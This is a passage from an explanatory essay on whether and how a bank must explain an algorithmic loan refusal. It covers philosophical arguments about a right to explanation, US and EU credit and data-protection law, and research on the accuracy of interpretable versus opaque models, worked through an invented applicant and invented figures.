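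A false reason can also lead someone to appeal on the wrong grounds. Suppose the bank turned Carol down because of a card debt that she has paid off, but told her in its letter that her income was too low. She will send in her accounts and lose the appeal, and nobody will check the card debt.

A bank could end up sending such letters without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it has a language model write many versions and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints. In the invented example, applicants who get the revealing letter contest 250 refusals. If a letter with a convincing false reason persuaded 85 percent of applicants, whether rightly or wrongly refused, they would contest only 150. The bank would keep the false letter, and 85 wrong refusals would go uncontested instead of 30.

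## What law and political philosophy require beyond acceptance

Many philosophers think the bank owes Carol the real reason for its refusal, even if it makes her angrier than an invented one would, because she needs it for more than peace of mind. They disagree with treating acceptance as the point of giving reasons, as a bank does when it keeps whichever letter draws the fewest complaints.

### Why the bank might owe Carol a reason

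*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) starts from a general theory of rights, in which people have a right to something if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a standing threat without burdening others too much. Vredenburgh calls the relevant interest informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's case to decision-makers and to adapt to their rules. Opaque decisions threaten this interest because people can't contest a rule, or plan around it, without knowing what it is.

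If Carol knows in January that the bank counts card balances against applicants, she can find another way to pay for her spring stock before she applies. If she learns this only after the bank refuses her, and she paid off her cards last month, she can send in the statement. If the bank is turning down every florist in the city because their income is seasonal, the florists can compare their refusal letters and take the pattern to a regulator or a newspaper. A false explanation would prevent all of this, even if Carol were satisfied with it.

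Vredenburgh argues for a right to two kinds of rule-based explanation. A causal explanation would tell Carol how the bank's rules led to her refusal, and a normative one would tell her why the bank thinks it should have those rules. Neither requires the bank to describe the model's inner workings, but it can hardly state the rules behind a model whose behaviour its own staff can't summarise.

Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people can't easily avoid. A welfare office clearly qualifies, and an online shop that won't sell someone headphones probably doesn't. Banks fall somewhere in between. Carol can try another bank, but that won't help if both banks buy credit scores from the same agency. She also can't easily replace her van without credit.

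Another argument for giving reasons is about power. If people are equals, nobody has a natural claim to decide for others, so anyone who decides for others needs a justification they could accept. John Rawls used this idea to argue that state power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. What people could reasonably accept may differ from what they do accept. Carol might be content with a refusal based on her gender if the bank hid the reason, and furious about one based on correct facts and a sound rule. On this view, her reaction doesn't settle whether either refusal was legitimate.

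The philosopher Seth Lazar extends the argument to algorithms. *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a note from his research group, MINT, summarises his view that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the person they refuse. Explaining decisions to the community matters for faults that can't be detected from a single refusal letter.

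Some theories of legitimacy put less weight on giving reasons. Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. An opaque system with an excellent record might pass that test, although people would still need evidence of the record. David Estlund has argued against rule by experts on the grounds that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to be in charge. Both theories fit a government agency better than a lender, because Carol's bank is declining to lend her its money, not telling her what to do.

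### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation gives the reason the bank refused Carol, while a justification shows that the bank was right to do so. (Workplace researchers use "justification" more narrowly, for a manager's own defence of a decision.) The causal letter, which cites her debt of $8,500 on cards with a $10,000 limit, explains the refusal. It justifies the refusal only if Carol really owes the money, people who use 85 percent of their card limits really default more often, and 10 percent is a sensible cut-off. Carol can check the debt against her card statement, but checking the rest requires the records of thousands of borrowers.

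A bank can explain a decision without justifying it. "We refused you because you are a woman" could be an accurate explanation of a decision that nobody could justify. Now suppose the bank shows that about 14 in 100 past borrowers with Carol's score defaulted, that the model is equally accurate for men and women, and that no available alternative predicts better. The bank would then have most of a justification for its policy, but it would not have explained to Carol why her score was 14 percent rather than 8.

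The best justification for a decision may also differ from its actual cause. A loan officer who dislikes florists might turn Carol down out of spite, even though her card debt would have been reason enough. If the officer's letter cites only the debt, the bank has justified the decision without explaining it. Someone who cares only about getting the right result may see little wrong with this, but anyone who thinks Carol is entitled to hold the officer to account will object, because the letter hides the motive she would need to know about.

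### The case against a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They reject both a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained and a right based on the idea that power needs a justification everyone could accept. They accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. But according to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

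One reason for doubt is that human decisions are opaque too. In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. A loan officer's account of why she refused Carol may be no more reliable. If Carol has no right to know what really moved the officer, it isn't obvious why she should have that right when the bank uses a model.

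But when people ask an official for reasons, they usually want something the official has to stand by, apply to the next case and defend on appeal. They can get that without a complete account of the official's psychology. A bank can also test a model, unlike an officer, by running Carol's application again with a lower card balance. And a faulty model can harm more people than a prejudiced officer, who deals only with her own customers, because it can repeat the same mistake at every branch.

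Another objection is that people should care whether a system works well rather than how it works. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Patients already take drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. This is a strong argument for testing a system when its average performance is in doubt, but it is weaker when the problem lies in a particular case. A trial can show that a drug helps most patients, but not that a pharmacist gave one of them the wrong pills.

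The objection about cost is harder to answer. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants it turns down each year, and has $200,000 to spend on the problem. It could send all 10,000 a detailed explanation at $20 each, and 150 of the wrongly refused applicants would get their refusals overturned. Or it could spend the money on better data and avoid 300 of the wrong refusals. With these invented numbers, better data helps twice as many people, though the 700 who are still wrongly refused may never find out that the bank made a mistake. Vredenburgh can't dismiss this comparison, because her theory supports a right to explanation only if the cost is tolerable.

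The burden of giving reasons also depends on the decision. An organisation may have to settle its criteria in advance to give reasons that applicants can check. A lender can do this fairly easily, since it knows what a default is and has records of thousands of them. An employer filling a new kind of job may have to learn which qualities matter as it goes, and could choose worse candidates if it committed to criteria beforehand. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, which suggests that the burden is tolerable at least in credit.

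The objections are therefore stronger against a general right than against Carol's claim to know which facts the bank held against her, because she can check those facts herself.

### What an American bank must tell her

US law gives Carol a right to reasons whether a person or a model refused her. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has another 30 days to answer. Carol wants the van for her business, but businesses with revenue of up to $1 million a year get nearly the same protection as consumers. The main differences are that the bank may tell her its decision orally and may give notice of her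 right to reasons when she applies instead of when it refuses her.

The bank considered five letters. The one with no reason would be lawful only if Carol had been told she could ask for the reason. The placebo letter, which says she did not qualify, would be unlawful. So would a letter saying her score was too low, because Regulation B specifically rules that out. The purpose letter, about protecting customers from debt, should be unlawful too, because it says nothing specific about her application. The causal letter would be lawful if card debt was the only principal reason. The bank doesn't have to give her a counterfactual.

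American applicants have a right to an explanation but not to a justification, because the official commentary on Regulation B requires very little beyond the reason itself. A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a note about Carol's card balances might be enough without any figures. The reason must be one the lender actually used, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

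If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to disclose any credit score it used, with the main factors behind that score. The bank must also tell Carol that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. If the card balance is wrong, this notice may help her more than the reason for the refusal, because it shows her where to get the error corrected.

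The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, withdrew a number of rules and guidance documents in 2025. Withdrawing guidance can't remove the duty to give specific reasons, because Congress put that duty in the Act itself. The bureau amended the regulation in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July. The amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, not the notices that lenders send after a refusal.

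The change on disparate impact still affects what Carol can do with her notice. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule falls more heavily on one group, such as women. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a lender might have to show that such a rule met a legitimate business need. The CFPB's amendments expressly eliminate that test, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB says the amendments clarify what the Act requires, while the National Consumer Law Center, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, considers them a serious loss of protection. Carol can still find out that her card debt counted against her, but if that factor puts women at a disadvantage, she can no longer use Regulation B to make the bank justify it on those grounds.

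### What the GDPR adds in Europe

If Carol sold flowers in Vienna, her rights would depend on how the bank made its decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, but it must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR protects her personal data even though the loan is for her business.

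Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question on 27 February 2025 in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator had turned the customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, though *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. The agency did not sufficiently explain to her how it had assessed her.

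According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, but did not require it. This information would be close to a counterfactual explanation.

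The word "actually" implies that the explanation must be faithful. If a bank took its reasons from a simpler, fairer-looking imitation of its model, it would not be describing what it applied to Carol. The bank also can't refuse to explain merely by calling the model a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it Carol may see.

The right has practical limits. Carol has to ask for the information, and the bank normally has a month to reply. If a loan officer meaningfully reviewed her case, the decision was not solely automated and Article 22 would not apply. European data protection authorities say that a token review doesn't count, so an officer who spends ten seconds approving whatever the model recommends should not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated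 decision if the lender relies heavily on it. This keeps the agency from avoiding Article 22 by saying that it only calculated a number, while the lender says that a person decided.

Both articles may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad package of amendments to EU digital law, described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council's revised text no longer includes a plan to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital-rights group EDRi. The consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement in the first half of 2027 on the parts of the package that don't concern the AI Act.

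### Article 86 of the AI Act and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which could help Carol if a loan officer had refused her on the basis of the model's output. Article 86 (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she thinks harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

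This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR right does. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. BEUC wants official guidelines to encourage companies to explain their decisions without being asked.

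It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86 or move the general date, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms, so Article 86 appears to have applied since August. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system falls under Article 86 yet.

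Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly after it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this would exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it didn't significantly change the design of its present model.

For the same refusal, then, the bank would owe Carol different things in New York and in Vienna.

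| Law | When it would cover Carol | What the bank would have to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Whoever or whatever made the decision | The specific principal reasons, here her card balances, or how to request them |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | If the bank relied on a credit report | The agency, any score used and its main factors, and her rights to a free copy and to dispute errors |
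| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | If the decision was solely automated | On request, which of her data the bank used and how, such as the effect of her card balances on her estimate of 14 percent |
| AI Act, Article 86 | If an officer decided using the model's output, though possibly not before December 2027 or for an unchanged older model | On request, what part the model played and the main elements of the decision, such as her estimate and the officer's own reasons |

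None of these laws requires the bank to prove to Carol that its model is sound. The AI Act's requirements on data quality and accuracy come closest to a duty to justify the system, but companies would have to show the authorities, rather than refused applicants, that they comply, and the EU has postponed those requirements.

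## How to weigh legitimacy against accuracy when choosing a system

The laws that cover Carol's refusal limit how her bank can use an opaque model, but none of them forbids one. The bank still has to choose between a scorecard she could check herself and an opaque model that may predict defaults better. It should first test whether the opaque model is more accurate. If it isn't, the bank can choose the scorecard without losing accuracy.

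### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models must be harder to understand. She argues that simple and complex models usually do about equally well when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as income and card debt, and analysts have prepared them properly. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 facts about a defendant. On data from Broward County, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences is about as accurate as COMPAS.

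The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts gain no accuracy from this secret model, but it doesn't show that complexity never helps. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS is secret rather than complex, and people could probably understand it if its owner published it.

Rudin's practical arguments are stronger. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries. Analysts who can follow a model also notice faults in its data. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on fixed data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

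Alex John London argues that a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so a blanket preference for simple models is "a lethal prejudice" without evidence of some offsetting benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) present this argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* and then argue against it. Agarwal's *Trade-offs between fairness and interpretability in machine learning* adds theoretical support for complex models by proving, within a formal framework, that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The proof doesn't show that a bank could find the better model with the data it has, or that the improvement would be worth having.

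Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate prediction doesn't by itself make a patient better. Doctors may ignore or misread a prediction they don't understand, so a less accurate model that they understand could do more good. This point is sound for hospitals, but it matters less to a bank whose model refuses people automatically.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured accuracy and understanding. They trained three kinds of opaque model and four kinds of interpretable model to predict which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The best opaque model was at most about one percentage point more accurate overall than the best interpretable one on either task.

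Schools can tutor only some students and tax assessors can inspect only some houses, so Bell and colleagues also checked what share of the cases each model ranked in its top quarter belonged there. For students, the best interpretable and opaque models tied at 77 percent. For houses, the best opaque model got 85 percent right and the best interpretable one 78 percent, which would mean nearly 380 more correct choices on a list of 5,400 houses, about a quarter of their data. Lenders also decide at a cut-off, so two models with similar overall accuracy could still produce quite different decisions for applicants near it.

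They then asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output and to pick the fact that mattered most to it. People did about as well with opaque models as with interpretable ones, and found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the fact at the top mattered most, although the instructions said otherwise. Publishing a simple model evidently doesn't guarantee people will understand it. But the opaque model in this test, a random forest, was no better than the decision tree at picking houses, so the study doesn't show that the most accurate model was also the easiest to understand. Predicting a model's output is also easier than Carol's task of finding out whether the model made a mistake about her.

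Recent comparisons mostly find small accuracy gaps between interpretable and opaque models. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an interpretable model scored 0.843 and the best opaque one 0.844. The interpretable model took a tenth of a second to process 88,413 people, while one of the opaque models took 19 minutes. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin.

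*XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. The best interpretable model came within 0.02 of the best opaque one on six, but was 0.064 behind on the seventh. The type of interpretable model mattered more. Logistic regression, a close relative of the scorecard, scored 0.701 against 0.716 for the best opaque model on one dataset, and 0.224 against 0.638 on another. The interpretable model that did best on most of the datasets was a neural network modified to make its workings readable, and Carol would find it very hard to redo its calculations by hand.

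*Improving Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have no objective measure of interpretability, so they can disagree about which models count as interpretable. This is one reason they still dispute whether such models are less accurate. Simplicity can also increase training time instead of reducing accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that methods designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. A bank with ordinary credit data can reasonably expect a small accuracy gap or none, but it has to build a good scorecard and measure the gap itself.

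### What people choose when they cannot have both

If the understandable system is less accurate, the bank might ask the public how much accuracy they would give up for it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When people didn't have to give anything up, they wanted AI systems they could understand, especially when the stakes were high and resources scarce. For example, they thought it more important to understand how an AI allocated vaccines if the flu was deadly or doses were short.

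In two of the studies, participants used a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. Zero meant indifference, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. In study 3B, 112 online workers considered five uses of AI, each with every combination of high or low stakes and plentiful or scarce resources. Their average was −0.36. In study 3C, 1,344 Americans, a nationally representative sample, each saw only one combination, and their average was −0.32.

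The same conditions that had made people want explanations also strengthened their preference for accuracy. High stakes moved the average towards accuracy by 0.42 in study 3B and 0.28 in study 3C, and scarcity moved it by 0.30 and 0.15. When a decision matters more, people have more reason to want both accuracy and an explanation, so researchers can only learn which they want more by having them choose between the two.

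The results support opaque models less strongly than the headline suggests. The test statistics imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral. Many answers must therefore have favoured explanation. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of stakes and scarcity in study 3C extremely small. They also acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. Few people would want a system that is never right, however clear it is, so the slider answers are weak evidence of how people would choose between 88 and 89 percent accuracy.

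Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) offered more realistic options in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*. They asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation to use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. One system was 75 percent accurate and fully transparent, another 85 percent accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95 percent accurate and not transparent. The average and spread of the answers imply that roughly a third of participants chose each system, even though the transparent one made five times as many errors as the opaque one. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were almost twice as high in medicine as in hiring or lending.

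Two British citizens' juries had split along similar lines after thinking for much longer. In 2019, 36 jurors in Manchester and Coventry spent five days hearing witnesses and discussing three hypothetical systems. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports their votes.

| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
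|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than an expert | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In health care, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. In recruitment, they doubted that a job had one best candidate, and wanted rejected candidates to learn how to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about bias in the data and wanted offenders to know what to change. Carol's case is closest to recruitment, since she can improve her application and try again.

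The witnesses may have contributed to the split. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, but for recruitment and criminal justice they heard from people who might use the systems, not from anyone a system might turn down. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that the jurors were more ambivalent than the official report suggests. The kidney votes partly support her, because 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important for the individual to get an explanation, yet 33 chose the system that gave almost none.

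### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Nearly all these people were choosing before anyone knew the outcome, and many were choosing for others. Before Carol applies, a more accurate model lowers her risk of a wrongful refusal. Once the bank has refused her, the model's average accuracy is little comfort, and she wants to know whether her refusal was a mistake. A bystander never has to ask that about a decision of their own. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That may be true of the patient who gets the kidney, but the patients still waiting have more reason to ask how kidneys are allocated.

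*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) shows that a survey of the general public can miss such differences. The study asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide welfare claims faster than officials but wrongly reject more of them. It concerns speed rather than interpretability, but it compares people who depend on the decisions with people who don't.

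In a representative American sample, people accepted on average about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. On a scale from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants scored 5.9 points lower than everyone else. In Britain, the gap was 5.7 points. Only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants, so the average mostly reflected the views of people with no claim at stake.

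In the British study, non-claimants also misjudged what claimants wanted, overestimating their willingness to let the AI decide by 4.2 points, even though Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing a claimant made no detectable difference. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Preferences didn't change when people were told that claimants could appeal to an official.

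In a third study, which asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI systems, claimants put about as much weight on accuracy as non-claimants did, but only half as much on speed. This difference may be what non-claimants were missing. A well-meaning official might wrongly assume that people short of money want a quick decision.

In an exploratory experiment, Nussberger and colleagues found that people who imagined being the patient wanted the same thing as people who imagined being responsible for the decision. But Dong and colleagues' non-claimants were bad at imagining someone else's position, so this is weak evidence that real patients would agree.

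Refused applicants shouldn't have the only say in the choice of system. Even those the bank was right to refuse may want a system they can argue with, and other customers pay for loans that go bad. A bank that consults people should report refused applicants' views separately, so that the views of the approved majority don't obscure them.

### Counting the mistakes that remain

The bank can't infer from preferences which system leaves fewer people wrongly refused, because that depends on how many wrongful refusals each model makes and how many are corrected on appeal. If a model makes E wrongful refusals and appeals correct a share r of them, E × (1 − r) remain.

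Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank refuses 10,000 people a year with either model. The opaque model wrongly refuses 800 of them and the interpretable one 1,000. Appeals correct 30 percent of the interpretable model's mistakes but only 5 percent of the opaque model's, because few applicants refused by the opaque model can tell that anything is wrong.

| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
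|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals at first | 800 | 1,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 40 | 300 |
| Wrongful refusals that remain | 760 | 700 |
| Appeals to review | 500 | 1,500 |
| Appeals wrongly granted | 20 | 55 |
| Cost of reviews, at $100 each | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of wrongly granted appeals, at $3,000 each | $60,000 | $165,000 |

The less accurate model ends up with 60 fewer wrongful refusals. It breaks even with the opaque model when 1,000 × (1 − r) = 760, or when the correction rate, r, is 24 percent. The result is sensitive to how many people appeal. If 40 percent of those wrongly refused appeal and three-quarters of them win, the correction rate is 30 percent. If only 30 percent appeal and the same share win, the rate falls to 22.5 percent, 775 wrongful refusals remain, and the opaque model is better.

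Avoiding those 60 wrongful refusals costs an extra $205,000, or about $3,400 each. A bank that loses $1,000 in profit on each good customer it turns away would choose the opaque model. But if Carol loses $5,000 in trade because she has no van, the interpretable model is better once her loss counts too, so the bank and its applicants can prefer different models even when they agree on every number.

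The table also assumes that the two models approve the same number of people who will default. If the interpretable model approved 100 more of them, at a cost of $3,000 each, the cost of avoiding a wrongful refusal would rise to about $8,400.

The correction rates are the least certain figures. Applicants can prove mistakes in their data, but not a wrong prediction of default. If applicants can prove only half of the interpretable model's mistakes, appeals have to correct 48 percent of those to reach the break-even rate. The opaque model's 5 percent rate could also change. If better letters raised it to 12.5 percent, the two models would tie at 700 uncorrected mistakes.

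Totals also don't show who benefits. People who would never appeal are better off with the model that makes fewer mistakes before appeals. Most people banned from r/pics gave up on a form that took about five minutes, and applicants without much time or confidence may do the same. A bank could then reduce its total wrongful refusals while making more of them among the people least likely to complain.

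However, appeals can also improve the model itself, as *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues. If successful appeals helped the bank find and fix a faulty data feed that caused 100 wrongful refusals a year, the interpretable model's wrongful refusals would fall from 1,000 to 900 the next year. Its correction rate would probably fall too, because the errors caused by the feed were the easy ones to prove.

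The comparison so far covers only accuracy, before and after appeals. Legitimacy affects the choice when the interpretable model leaves more mistakes after appeals. Suppose it leaves 770 wrongful refusals a year and the opaque model leaves 760. Someone who thinks Carol is entitled to reasons she can check may still prefer the interpretable model, but they have to defend the ten extra refusals. Ten seems defensible, but 200 would be much harder to justify. Higher fairness ratings are a poor reason to accept any extra wrongful refusals, because the bank can often raise the ratings by rewriting its letters, whichever model it uses.

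Accuracy also needs an agreed target. Lenders know roughly what they mean by a default, but Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* points out that many public policies are compromises between people who want different things, while an algorithm needs a clear goal. Its example is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic stopped exams. If people never agreed on what an agency should aim for, predicting its chosen target more accurately adds little legitimacy, and explaining the model won't settle the disagreement.

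### Options between the extremes

Besides using the opaque model or the scorecard alone, the bank could have a loan officer review each of the opaque model's refusals. The officer could consider things that aren't in the data, such as Carol's orders for spring weddings, but can't easily tell what the model has already taken into account. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and that many may not know this. A bank also has little incentive to make the review thorough, because even minimal scrutiny made court decisions seem fairer.

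Another option is to audit the opaque model. Auditors can look for discrimination across thousands of decisions and recheck refusals at random. In the invented example, rechecking 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals would cost $100,000, the same as the interpretable model's extra appeals. If the auditors recognised every mistake, they would correct about 80, and appeals at the old rate would leave 684 uncorrected, fewer than with the interpretable model. Audits would also help people who never appeal. The main objection is that auditors can't recognise every mistake either. If they caught only half, 722 mistakes would remain, and the people affected would still have no reasons they could check.

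Explaining the opaque model's decisions afterwards costs less than either alternative and might raise the correction rate to the required 12.5 percent. But some explanations would misrepresent how the model reached its decision, and applicants who relied on them would appeal on the wrong grounds.

The bank could also use an interpretable model for refusals only. The opaque model would screen everyone first, and a scorecard would decide on those it didn't approve, so every refusal would come with the scorecard's actual reason. If both models wrongly refuse the same 600 people, wrongful refusals would fall to 600 before any appeals. But the bank would lend to anyone either model approved. If each model alone would make 500 bad loans, 300 of them to the same people, the two together would make 700.

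The reasons would also be incomplete. Carol's letter would correctly say that she failed the scorecard because of her card debt. Her neighbour might have the same debt and fail the same scorecard, but get a loan because the opaque model had already approved him. Carol's letter would not explain why the bank treated them differently.

van der Veer and colleagues suggest running a simple model beside a complex one and showing users both results. A bank could send the cases where they disagree to a loan officer. But the officer may have no good way to decide which model is right, and when both make the same mistake there is no disagreement to notice. That could happen often. In the cardiovascular study, the interpretable model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the opaque models built from decision trees.

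Rudin would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the opaque model. Her stronger proposal is to ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. She accepts that if governments applied this too broadly, companies might stop building useful systems. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. But a company that wants to sell an opaque model has no reason to build a good scorecard for comparison. Rudin answers that a careless attempt would invite criticism, but this works only if outsiders can get the data and build a better scorecard. A regulator could also require the company to report how many wrongful refusals remain after appeals, because on accuracy alone the opaque model in the invented example would be ahead by 200.
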